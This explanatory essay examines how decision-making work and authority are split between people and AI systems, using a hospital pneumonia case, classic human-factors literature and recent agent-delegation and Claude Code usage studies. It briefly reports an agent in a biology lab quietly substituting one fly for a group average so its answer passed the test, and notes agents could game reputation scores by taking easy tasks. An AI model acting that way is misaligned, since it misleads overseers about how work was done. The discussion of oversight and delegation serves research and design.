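# How to Model the Division of Cognition and Authority Between People and AI Systems

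## What is divided when people and AI work on a decision

Doctors, judges, loan officers and pilots now make many of their decisions with the help of AI systems. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), economics, psychology and law examine how they do it. People and machines divide both the thinking that goes into such a decision and the right to make it, and whoever does the thinking need not be the one with the right to decide.

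In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital has to decide whether to keep a patient with pneumonia on a ward or send him home with antibiotics. He is an elderly man with a fever, a cough and a shadow on his chest X-ray, and the hospital is short of beds. An AI system uses the X-ray, his blood results and his medical record to estimate the risk that he will get dangerously worse. A doctor signs the order to admit him or send him home.

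The decision to admit a patient or send them home has at least eight parts, or decision functions. For each one, we can ask who does the work and who decides. The table gives one possible set of answers.

| Decision function | In the pneumonia case | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A safe recovery without a needless hospital stay | AI system summarises the patient's recorded wishes | Patient and doctor |
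| Framing the options | Ward, home, or home with a nurse's visit | AI system lists what is available tonight | Doctor |
| Setting the criteria | How much risk is too much for going home | AI system works out how past patients fared | Hospital's senior doctors |
| Analysing evidence | X-ray, blood results, history | AI system | Doctor, who says what counts and when there is enough |
| Choosing | Admit or discharge | AI system ranks the options | Doctor |
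| Acting | Bed, drugs, transport | Nurse; AI system books the bed | Doctor |
| Monitoring and stopping | Watching his oxygen level, reversing the plan if it falls | AI system tracks the readings | Nurse and doctor |
| Answering for the result | Explaining the decision to the family or an inquiry | AI system drafts the record | Doctor and hospital |

Either of the two right-hand columns can change while the other stays the same. If a radiologist reads the X-ray instead of the AI system, the doctor still decides whether the reading settles anything. If the hospital sends the system's ranking straight to the bed office, the work of choosing stays the same, but the doctor no longer has a say in the choice. The two columns are harder to separate in the last row, because software can draft an account of what happened but can't be struck off the medical register.

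### Execution, governance and two kinds of authority

The "work" column covers execution, which means carrying out steps. The AI system executes when it measures the shadow on the X-ray and computes a risk. The "decides" column is harder to define and requires three more terms.

Cognitive governance is control over the direction of the thinking. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) divides it into setting the goal and criteria, choosing the next step, deciding when to stop, and making the final judgment. The doctor governs when she decides that living alone counts against sending the man home, asks for another blood test, and then declares the evidence sufficient. Carrying out any step also involves small choices, such as which patch of the X-ray to measure, but Ru does not count these as governance. Execution and governance are two of the five dimensions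 in Ru's framework. Ru took the term "cognitive governance" from earlier work and presents it as a working concept. It can be used to describe cases, but there is no agreed way to measure it yet.

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. In the hospital, it belongs to whoever the rules allow to sign an admission. Real authority is effective control over what gets chosen, regardless of who holds that right. Both terms come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, in which the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) tried to explain why shareholders have so little control over boards, and boards over executives. Their explanation, which they also put into equations, is based on who has information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate. But if only the subordinate has studied the options, and their aims are not too far apart, the superior does better to accept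 the subordinate's proposal than to choose without information. When she approves it, the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

In this account, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance and doesn't require laziness. Overload and urgency make it more common, because they leave a superior too little time to learn about each decision. A doctor with twenty patients waiting at three in the morning faces both. If she signs whatever the AI system recommends, she keeps her formal authority, but the system's output determines who gets a bed.

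Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, and their subordinate has private interests in perks, a career and avoiding effort. Their argument about information therefore applies to AI systems more easily than their argument about interests. An AI system has no career, but its recommendations can still differ from what the doctor wants. If its developers tuned it to save bed-days, it will lean towards discharge, whether or not anything in it resembles a motive.

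Governance and real authority overlap but are not the same. A doctor who reads every file and overrules the system once or twice a week has real authority over the choice. But if the system flags only patients whose risk is above 5 per cent, and she has never asked where that threshold came from, then someone else, possibly the software company, governs the criteria.

### The same signature, two different decisions

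If the doctor governs, the AI system might read the X-ray, pull the man's history, compare him with thousands of earlier patients and recommend discharge. The doctor asks what the estimate assumes about care at home. It assumes that someone is there, but he lives alone. She decides that a man with his oxygen level should not spend the night by himself, has the system redo the estimate with a fresh blood result, and admits him. The AI system has done nearly all the work, but the doctor has made every decision in the four minutes she spent on the case.

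Now suppose that the system opens the case with a form headed "Low-risk pneumonia: confirm suitable for discharge". The form has six fields, none of which covers whether the man has anyone at home. The doctor spends most of an hour listening to his chest, reading the X-ray herself, telephoning his family doctor and adding up the score by hand. The total falls below the cut-off printed on the form, so she sends him home. She has done almost everything that a doctor can do for such a patient, but the form had already fixed the goal (to confirm a discharge), the options, the criteria and the stopping point, which came when all six fields were full.

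Ru describes both possibilities in general terms. A person can hand over retrieval, drafting and calculation but keep control of the problem, or do many of the operations personally but take the framing and the standards from the machine. Counting how often people use AI therefore reveals little about who directs the work. By such a count, the doctor with the form looks like the more independent of the two. Similarly, two people may each use an AI system ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to supply the central argument.

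Ru offers this as a hypothesis and says it would be weakened if records of who governed added nothing to predictions based on the amount of use. The distinction would then lose much of its value to researchers, but it would keep some for a hospital, which has to know who set the cut-off either way.

### From Fitts's list to its critics

Engineers faced the problem of dividing work between people and machines long before there was any significant AI. In 1951, ten American psychologists wrote a report, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, for the US board planning the future of air traffic control. To help decide which functions people should perform and which machines should, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists the strengths of each. People surpassed the machines of the day in six abilities: detecting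 faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines surpassed people in five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

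The report is more careful than its reputation suggests. It warns that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and it describes some of its own statements as little better than informed opinion. It also sketches four possible roles for people: no role at all, monitoring an automatic system, performing only the critical functions, and full control with good data equipment. Fitts and colleagues distrusted monitoring most. They argued that people who watch a machine that rarely fails get bored, sometimes fall asleep, and cannot take over in an emergency they have not been following. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead, but listed the weakness of human monitors among the hypotheses that still needed testing.

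Their one rule on authority was that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide. Aghion and Tirole's theory starts from organisations in which one person has the right to decide and another has the information.

The human column of the Fitts list is out of date. It includes perceiving patterns and generalising from past experience, and the AI system in the pneumonia case does both when it reads an image and draws on past patients. The method has nevertheless persisted. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for dividing functions.

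The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider divided the work differently. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that his choice of what to work on depended embarrassingly often on how much clerical labour it would take. He knew this was a sample of one, but *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) uses it to develop the idea of a close partnership between people and computers. In the terms used above, people govern by setting the goals, forming the hypotheses, fixing the criteria and evaluating the results, and computers execute the routine work in between.

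Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was ready to concede that machines would do most of the thinking in the distant future. He also expected many contributions to blend until nobody could separate them. For example, if the doctor and the AI system both recall similar patients, and the system then suggests what she was already inclined to do, it is hard to say who made the choice. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of such proposals, traces the idea of the machine as an equal colleague to Licklider and contrasts him with the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described computers as tools for extending the human intellect. But Licklider's own text is less egalitarian than that, since he wrote that the computer would accept "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching.

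Fitts and colleagues warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand. Their list leaves out such effects on people, though, and a designer who takes it literally will give each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Dekker and Woods (2002) attacked that way of dividing work in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automation changes the human work that remains and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it, so a list of who does what misses automation's main effect. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along.

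*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) retells a study that Cook and Woods published in 1996 on new monitoring equipment for patients on heart-lung bypass. The equipment was meant to help anaesthetic teams watch the patient, but the teams first had to work around it to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and called that window up. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time. No comparison of human and machine abilities would have listed this job. Similarly, once the AI system reads the X-rays, the pneumonia doctor has to judge readings she did not make, which requires knowing when the system tends to go wrong.

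Hollnagel and Dekker are less fair to Fitts himself. They quote him as complaining that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", which implies that he wanted to adapt people to machines. The line comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook. The foreword to the 1951 report quotes it, then notes with evident approval that designers were coming to accept the opposite principle of fitting machines to people.

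De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory meant to explain which functions end up with machines. They think it captures the main regularity, that functions are automated when machines do them better. They may well be right, but they also say that the list, read this way, is not meant to guide engineering decisions, so Dekker and Woods's objection still applies to anyone who uses it for design. Dekker and Woods's critique also extends to scales of automation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) presents this criticism along with replies from the researchers Kaber and Endsley, who point out that the levels on such scales can change over time and that designers have to divide control somehow.

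The objection also applies to the table of eight functions, because its rows are not independent. If the hospital gives the analysis of evidence to the AI system, the doctor's part in choosing changes, even though the table still lists "doctor" for that function. The table describes an arrangement at one moment, and a hospital that changes one cell has to review the other fifteen.

Researchers and designers have proposed five broad models for dividing work between people and AI systems. In the first, the AI system is an executor that carries out steps people have planned and chosen. In the second, it is an autonomous agent that receives a goal and chooses and takes the steps itself. The third is a scale of automation, which places each task at some level between all-human and all-machine. The fourth, the joint cognitive system, treats people and machines as a single unit that thinks and acts.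 In the fifth, shared cognition under human control, people and the AI system share the thinking, but people must keep control of the goal, the criteria, the stopping point and the final judgment.

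## AI as executor: people plan and decide, the system carries out

Most software has always been an executor. A person plans and chooses the steps, and the machine performs them. To send an email, someone opens the mail program, types the message, enters an address and presses "send", and the program sends the message and does nothing else. In *Symbiotic AI*, Bovo, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement command-and-control and expect it to give way to systems that take a goal in ordinary words and work out the steps themselves.

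In the pneumonia case, the executor model divides the eight functions like this:

| Decision function | What people decide | What the AI system carries out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Patient and doctor want a safe recovery without a needless stay | Nothing |
| Framing the options | Doctor lists ward, home, and home with a nurse's visit | Looks up which are available tonight |
| Setting the criteria | Senior doctors fix the highest acceptable risk for going home, say 5 per cent | Nothing |
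| Analysing evidence | Doctor picks the tests and says which past patients to compare him with | Measures the shadow on the X-ray, calculates the risk |
| Choosing | Doctor admits or discharges | Nothing |
| Acting | Doctor orders the bed, drugs and transport | Books the bed, sends the prescription |
| Monitoring and stopping | Doctor sets the oxygen level at which the plan changes | Tracks the readings, sounds an alarm at that level |
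| Answering for the result | Doctor and hospital | Keeps a log of every step |

The system can still do most of the work, but it never picks the next step. It also no longer ranks the options for the doctor, because a ranking would give her a default choice.

### Why people should keep the plan

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has defended a version of this model since at least 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted "software agents" that act on their own initiative. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he denies that computers are teammates, collaborators or partners. The paper treats automation and human control as separate quantities, plotted on a two-axis grid, and Shneiderman usually wants plenty of both. He calls software that offers both a "supertool". Tong considers him Engelbart's modern successor.

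Shneiderman's argument is partly about effectiveness. In a book extract that appeared as *Hitting the Books*, he describes a team that had a rescue robot send its operators text messages about what its camera picked up. A picture would have given them more information, faster. He blames the teammate metaphor for leading designers to copy human abilities when machines have better ones of their own. However, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, points out that "teammate" can mean either a machine that cooperates with people on a shared problem or an artificial stand-in for a human colleague. The rescue robot example is an argument only against building stand-ins.

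Shneiderman's argument from responsibility is stronger. Computers are never liable or accountable, he writes, so a person has to be. With the Da Vinci surgical robot, for example, a surgeon guides the instruments from a console, so it is clear that the surgeon performed the operation. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that machines must therefore be designed so that the people who answer for an outcome can anticipate what the machine will do. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of his approach, treats clear responsibility as the principle behind every kind of machine he recommends.

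tianpan.co's *The Inverted Agent*, a 2026 post on a software practitioner's blog, turns the same idea into a product. Most AI agents draw up a plan and ask the user to click "approve". In the inverted version, the user writes the plan as a list of named steps, which she can reorder, split or delete, and the model runs a step only when she asks for it. It may suggest what to do next, but the suggestion remains a draft until she accepts it.

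The post recommends this design for work that meets five conditions: the user is accountable, a wrong plan does more harm than a wrong step, the user knows things the system can't observe, some steps are irreversible, and the user would check the output anyway. The pneumonia doctor's work meets all five. The post also says professionals who refused autonomous agents adopt inverted ones, but it gives no figures.

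Step-by-step control also keeps errors local. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the program displays the model's output, but the output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between branches that programmers wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, it decides which tools to use, in what order and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

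In their analysis, a third-level error means an unsuitable tool, while fourth-level errors cascade from one step to the next. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step run is free of error only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of ten). A doctor who looks at each result before ordering the next step has a chance to catch a mistake before later steps build on it, though her checking doesn't make mistakes rarer.

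Mitchell and colleagues only partly endorse the executor model. They oppose the fifth level but accept "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control. They relied on earlier research, industry surveys, news reports and product marketing, and did not measure accident rates. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is good evidence for requiring a human check before an irreversible act, but it provides little evidence on whether people should plan every step.

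The third benefit is that people who plan the work keep understanding it. A doctor who chose the tests knows why there is a second blood sample and is more likely to notice an odd result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design and long use of AI agents, by contrast, wear down the abilities that oversight requires.

Tools can have such effects too. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, reports the researcher Chirag Shah's objection that calling AI "just a tool" may understate what is at stake. Shah wrote that a hammer does not change what its users believe they know. Shneiderman conceded in 2020 that people may lose the skills they need when automation fails. Planning probably does more to preserve a person's understanding of the plan than of the steps. A doctor who always has the system measure the shadow may forget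 how to measure it herself.

### One instruction, two defensible answers

The executor model assumes that an instruction settles what to do. Suppose the doctor tells the AI system to estimate the man's risk at home from "past patients like him". The system could look at 3,000 patients with similar ages, blood results and X-rays who went home, and find that 4 per cent of them got dangerously worse. Or it could count only the 60 who also lived alone, and find that 7 of them, about 12 per cent, got dangerously worse.

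A competent statistician could defend either method. The large group gives a steady figure, but many of its members had someone at home to notice if they deteriorated. The small group resembles the man more closely, but with so few patients the true risk could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 22 per cent. The hospital's limit is 5 per cent, so the first method supports sending him home and the second supports keeping him in. The doctor sees only one number and may not know there was a choice of method.

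Next time she can add "who live alone", but the system will still have to decide how many years to go back, what to do with records that have no household information, and whether to count patients who fell ill again and went to a different hospital.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call this delegating discretion as well as action, where discretion is the judgment about which procedure to follow. They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on its ordinary tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance. The researchers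 found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

The goal was clear and the number was acceptable, so the error was entirely in how the task was done. Passi and Singh add that scientists hide similar judgments in their own papers behind phrases such as "removed outliers".

Shneiderman's own examples also give the system some discretion. He describes a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief. In a simple version, the patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for six to ten minutes. In the version he prefers, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but sensors and machine learning choose the size of the dose, which in most hospitals would count as a medical decision.

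### Who decides in 400,000 coding sessions

When a person plans every step, the system also can't work faster than that person plans. The tianpan.co post acknowledges that the inverted agent is slower and more expensive than an autonomous one, and contrasts a user who spends 30 minutes on a 12-step plan with one who wants an answer in 90 seconds. It argues that the inverted agent should instead be compared with doing the work by hand. That comparison is reasonable for a lawyer drafting a settlement letter, but not for airbags or pacemakers, which Shneiderman leaves to the machine because nobody could react in time.

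Programmers mostly don't plan every step, though they could. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, an AI model listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run.

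On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. In Anthropic's summary, people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

A typical session had about four rounds, and each user request led Claude to take around ten actions. A user who ordered every action separately would have had to give roughly 40 instructions instead of four. Claude took about 8 actions per request when people made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

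The people who knew most about their task got the most work out of each instruction. Anthropic's classifier rated this knowledge separately from programming skill, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which rules a script had to enforce. Novices' requests led to about 5 actions each, and experts' requests to about 12. Novices achieved success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people at intermediate level or above. If these figures are right, understanding the goal and the criteria well can make up for giving up control of many steps.

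These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the product and could not observe whether anyone later used the code. It also excluded sessions that ran without human participation, which make up a substantial share of use. AI models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so writing clearly may have raised a user's scores on both. The percentages count every decision equally, whether it involves naming a file or designing a database.

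Whether the "how" decisions count as mere execution depends on how execution is defined. In Ru's framework, choosing the next step is part of cognitive governance, and Claude chose most of its next steps within each run of ten actions. Some of the choices that Anthropic classes as execution can also matter a great deal. If an agent writes a hospital's software in a programming language that the hospital's technicians don't know, they won't be able to repair it.

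A workable test for leaving a choice to the system is whether the person in charge would be equally content with any option. The name of a temporary file usually passes, but the choice between 3,000 patients and 60 does not. Even by Anthropic's own definitions, Claude made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions, whereas a strict executor would make none.

Claude Code is also a difficult case for Mitchell and colleagues' argument against fully autonomous agents. It writes and runs new code, which puts it at the fifth and highest level of their scale, but their introduction objects only to systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". In early 2025 they found no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents, but so many people now use coding agents that this is hard to maintain for every system at that level.

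### Tighter plans and reversible steps

Defenders of the executor model can answer that the doctor's instruction was too loose. In his 2026 note, Shneiderman proposes control panels that display choices a user might not think to make. For example, he says that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. A panel for the risk estimate could offer "all patients" and "patients living alone" side by side. This would solve the doctor's problem if the panel's designer had thought to include both options.

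tianpan.co would also change how developers test such systems. They would check whether the model had carried out each step as written, and count it as a fault if the model skipped or merged steps, even when the result was good. A test like that would have caught the agent that used one fly, as long as the plan said to average each fly separately.

Writing such plans takes work, and the biology laboratory debated how much of the method to include in its instructions. A minimal version gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal version added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The project's supervisor worried that the maximal version would "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent little to do except assemble the parts. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal instructions and cost more to run with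 the maximal ones. Passi and Singh think that users who have to spell out every important detail lose the benefit of delegating.

A hospital can spread that effort over many patients by having its senior doctors decide once which past patients to compare, then using their rule for everyone. This gives the AI system less discretion, but it also gives less to the doctor on duty, who now has to follow criteria someone else chose.

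The other reply is to make steps reversible, so that a bad choice of "how" does little harm. Shneiderman's design rules call for rapid, incremental and reversible actions. When a phone camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can tap the person's face to correct it. A doctor can likewise cancel a bed reservation, but she can't take back a dose of a drug. For irreversible steps, tianpan.co recommends that the user put them in the plan herself, because by the time the system asks for her approval, it has already framed the decision.

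Before reversing a step, somebody also has to notice that it went wrong. The camera's mistake is visible on the screen, but a doctor can't tell by looking whether a risk should be 4 per cent or 12. In another of the laboratory's tasks, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate in a walking fly. He also liked using a simple speed cut-off to separate the two states because he could see it on the graph, though he accepted that other methods might be valid. The hospital could have the system print, next to each estimate, how many patients it used and what it matched them on. A doctor who read "3,000 patients, household not considered" would know to ask for an estimate that took household into account.

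The system could also stop and ask whenever an instruction left something open, but almost every instruction does, and a doctor with twenty patients waiting doesn't have time to answer every question. The system would therefore have to work out which gaps matter for this patient, which takes some of the judgment that the executor model reserves for the doctor.

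## AI as autonomous agent: people set goals and delegate the decisions

A hospital that trusts an AI system to judge which gaps in an instruction matter could also let it fill them. In the autonomous-agent model, a person gives the system a goal and limited authority, and the system plans the steps, chooses between options, acts and reports back. The doctor now tells it to get the man through his pneumonia safely without a needless stay, instead of telling it to measure the shadow and compare him with past patients. The hospital's rules limit what the system may do on its own.

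| Decision function | What people decide | What the agent decides or does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Patient and doctor want a safe recovery without a needless stay | Nothing |
| Framing the options | Hospital rules some out, such as a transfer to another town | Finds the rest, including a bed that will be free at six |
| Setting the criteria | Senior doctors fix the highest acceptable risk for going home, say 5 per cent | Settles what the rule leaves open, such as which past patients to compare him with |
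| Analysing evidence | Nothing, unless the agent asks | Orders tests, reads the X-ray, decides when it has enough |
| Choosing | Doctor decides only the cases outside the agent's limits | Admits or discharges |
| Acting | Hospital lists the actions that need a signature, such as new drugs | Books the bed, the transport or the nurse |
| Monitoring and stopping | Doctor can halt the plan at any time | Tracks the readings, changes the plan, calls the doctor |
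| Answering for the result | Doctor and hospital | Reports what it did and why |

In this table, people make most of their decisions before the patient arrives. The senior doctors might set the 5 per cent limit in January, and the agent applies it in March to a man with a cough. If his case stays within the limits, the doctor on duty may never open his file. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agent has real authority over ordinary cases, but the hospital has granted that authority openly and can write down where it ends.

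### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this arrangement supervisory control long before there were AI agents. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes his strictest definition, in which people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that runs its own control loop. The computer measures something, compares the reading with a target and corrects the difference without human input. A pilot who enters an altitude and lets the autopilot hold it is a supervisor in this sense, and so is an operator at a chemical plant or a nuclear power station. The supervisor plans, programs the computer, watches it, diagnoses faults, steps in when necessary and learns from what happened.

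An AI agent goes further than an autopilot. An autopilot's target is a number that somebody typed in, whereas a goal such as "a safe recovery without a needless stay" needs interpreting before anyone can measure it. An agent with a web browser can also reach systems that nobody had in mind when they set it up, while an autopilot can move only the controls that its builders connected to it. The human's job still includes keeping watch for long periods, and Fitts and colleagues doubted in 1951 that people do this well.

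### Handing over a task, step by step

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a procedure for handing over tasks whose steps nobody has fixed in advance. In this account, delegation divides up work and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The delegator, who hands over the task, and the delegatee, who takes it on, can each be a person or an AI system.

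The delegator first assesses the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics to consider, including how difficult the task is, how much harm failure would do, how much private information it requires and how subjective success is. For a short, predictable and unimportant task, such as a doctor checking how many beds are free, the delegation procedure can take more effort than the task is worth, so they would let the delegator skip it.

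For anything larger, the delegator divides the task into pieces under a rule called contract-first decomposition. It hands over a piece only if somebody can check the result precisely, and divides the piece again if the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check. It also marks the pieces that need a person.

Then it allocates the pieces. Tomašev and colleagues imagine online markets in which agents and people bid for tasks, show certificates of their skills and sign contracts that specify the checks and the penalties. The system would also send people some tasks it could do itself, to keep them in practice. A hospital with half a dozen approved AI systems has little need for an auction, but it still has to decide how much freedom each delegatee gets, which is the last part of this step. That freedom ranges from "atomic execution", in which the agent follows a strict specification,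 to open-ended delegation, in which it can break up the goal and pursue sub-goals of its own. Atomic execution is the executor model, kept here for narrow tasks.

An agent's authority consists of permissions. It can have standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In fields such as health care, Tomašev and colleagues want each permission to cover one task and expire when the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of its work may pass on only the permissions that part requires, so the agent that books the man's transport gets his address but not his blood results. Agents with good records get more freedom, and an agent whose record suddenly drops loses its permissions at once. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can exploit this scheme by taking only easy tasks to build up a good record.

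The delegator monitors the agent while it works, either by checking only its results or by also following its process. Following the process requires more resources, but Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the answer. The pneumonia estimate is such a task, because the delegator can't tell from the figure alone which past patients the agent used. Reading the agent's written reasoning may help, although it doesn't always match what the model did.

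When the work is finished, somebody has to verify it before the delegator closes the task. Tomašev and colleagues describe four methods:

- The delegator inspects the result itself, as it might with a transport booking.
- A trusted third party inspects it. A radiologist could check a reading of the X-ray.
- The agent supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular program correctly, without revealing the patient's data.
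- Several agents assess the result, and those that agree with the majority earn a reward.

The last two methods prove less than they may appear to. A proof that the agent ran the agreed calculation doesn't show that the calculation was right for this man. A majority of agents built on the same model may share the same mistake, a danger the paper raises when it discusses reliance on a few models.

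### Who answers along a chain of agents

An agent given a task can delegate part of it to another agent. Suppose the hospital's agent, A, asks a home-care company's agent, B, to arrange the man's return home, and B asks a transport firm's agent, C, to send a car. The hospital has no contract with the transport firm and may not be able to see what C does. In the framework, B checks C's work and signs a report on it. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C properly. If the car leaves the man at the wrong address, A holds B responsible even if C was at fault, and B seeks compensation from C.

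As delegation chains get longer, the person at the top can't reasonably audit every link. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and ask the person for fresh authority.

Shneiderman's objection that computers are never liable complicates the first choice, because it applies to B and C as much as to any other software. The framework has agents deposit money that they lose if they fail, but the money belongs to the agent's owner. A firebreak of this kind works only if a company or person is answerable for the agent and can pay or lose a licence. Otherwise the nearest human is likely to take the blame. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against this, and borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person whom an organisation puts in the chain to absorb liability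 without giving them control.

The framework is a design, and much of it hasn't been built yet. A2A, a protocol that agents already use to find and message each other, accepts a task as complete once the delegatee marks it complete, with no further check. In *How agents can delegate better*, a version of the paper for Google Cloud's customers, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) write that the research "prove[s]" how delegation involves intelligence. The original paper argues for that view but reports no experiments.

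### Checking and undoing

Two of the eleven characteristics, verifiability and reversibility, matter most in deciding how much a person can safely delegate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bed bookings and 1,000 discharge decisions, and gets 2 per cent of each wrong. When a booking is wrong, a nurse finds the bed occupied and the patient has another within ten minutes. A wrong discharge sends home a patient with worsening pneumonia, and the first sign of trouble may be an ambulance call two days later. A sensible hospital would therefore let the agent make bookings alone but keep a doctor involved in discharges, even though the agent is equally accurate at both.

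Being easy to check can partly make up for being hard to undo, and vice versa. Nobody can take back a dose of a drug, but a program can compare the dose with the patient's weight and kidney function before a nurse gives it. A summary of the man's medical history is hard to check without rereading the whole file, but it does no harm until someone relies on it. Sending him home is both hard to check and hard to undo. Even the outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was right, because a patient who recovers at home may have had a 12 per cent risk and been lucky.

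Contract-first decomposition can help with part of this. "Is he safe at home?" is hard to verify, but the agent can break it into questions with checkable answers, such as whether anyone lives with him, whether his oxygen level has held steady for six hours and whether a nurse can visit tomorrow. Someone must still judge whether those answers add up to "safe enough", and dividing the question further won't remove that judgment. Tomasev and Yadav accept that some parts of a task will always need subjective assessment, and they consider it useful to find those parts because doing so shows where to use people's time.

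This also helps explain why programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. They can test code before releasing it and go back to the previous version if it fails. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

### The case for handing over more

An executor has to wait for its next instruction from a doctor who, at three in the morning, has twenty patients. An agent could start on each case as soon as the blood results arrived and recheck all twenty every few minutes. Delay also does harm, for example when a patient who needs oxygen is still in the waiting room. A fair comparison is between the agent and a doctor who has four minutes for each patient, not an ideal doctor with an hour.

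Businesses already use agents for high-volume work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a team at Adobe that keeps prices and promotions up to date on web pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages. Agents build and verify the pages, and engineers review the finished changes.

The range of tasks that agents can finish unaided is also growing quickly. METR, a research group, measures it by how long the tasks take people. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Newer models can complete longer ones. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, partly so that the test could still measure models as they improved (METR, 2026). The estimates are rough,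 since METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks. A 50 per cent success rate is useful only where someone can tell which attempts succeeded.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

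### How much freedom users give Claude Code

The same study, published in February 2026, examined millions of interactions to find out how much autonomy people grant in practice. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so users were probably also becoming more willing to let the agent run.

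By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

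These two trends are compatible because beginners and experienced users intervene at different points. A beginner who reads every request can refuse a bad command before it runs, and so has little reason to interrupt. Someone who has turned on automatic approval cannot do this, and has to watch the work and interrupt when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring the run, which is what Sheridan's supervisors do.

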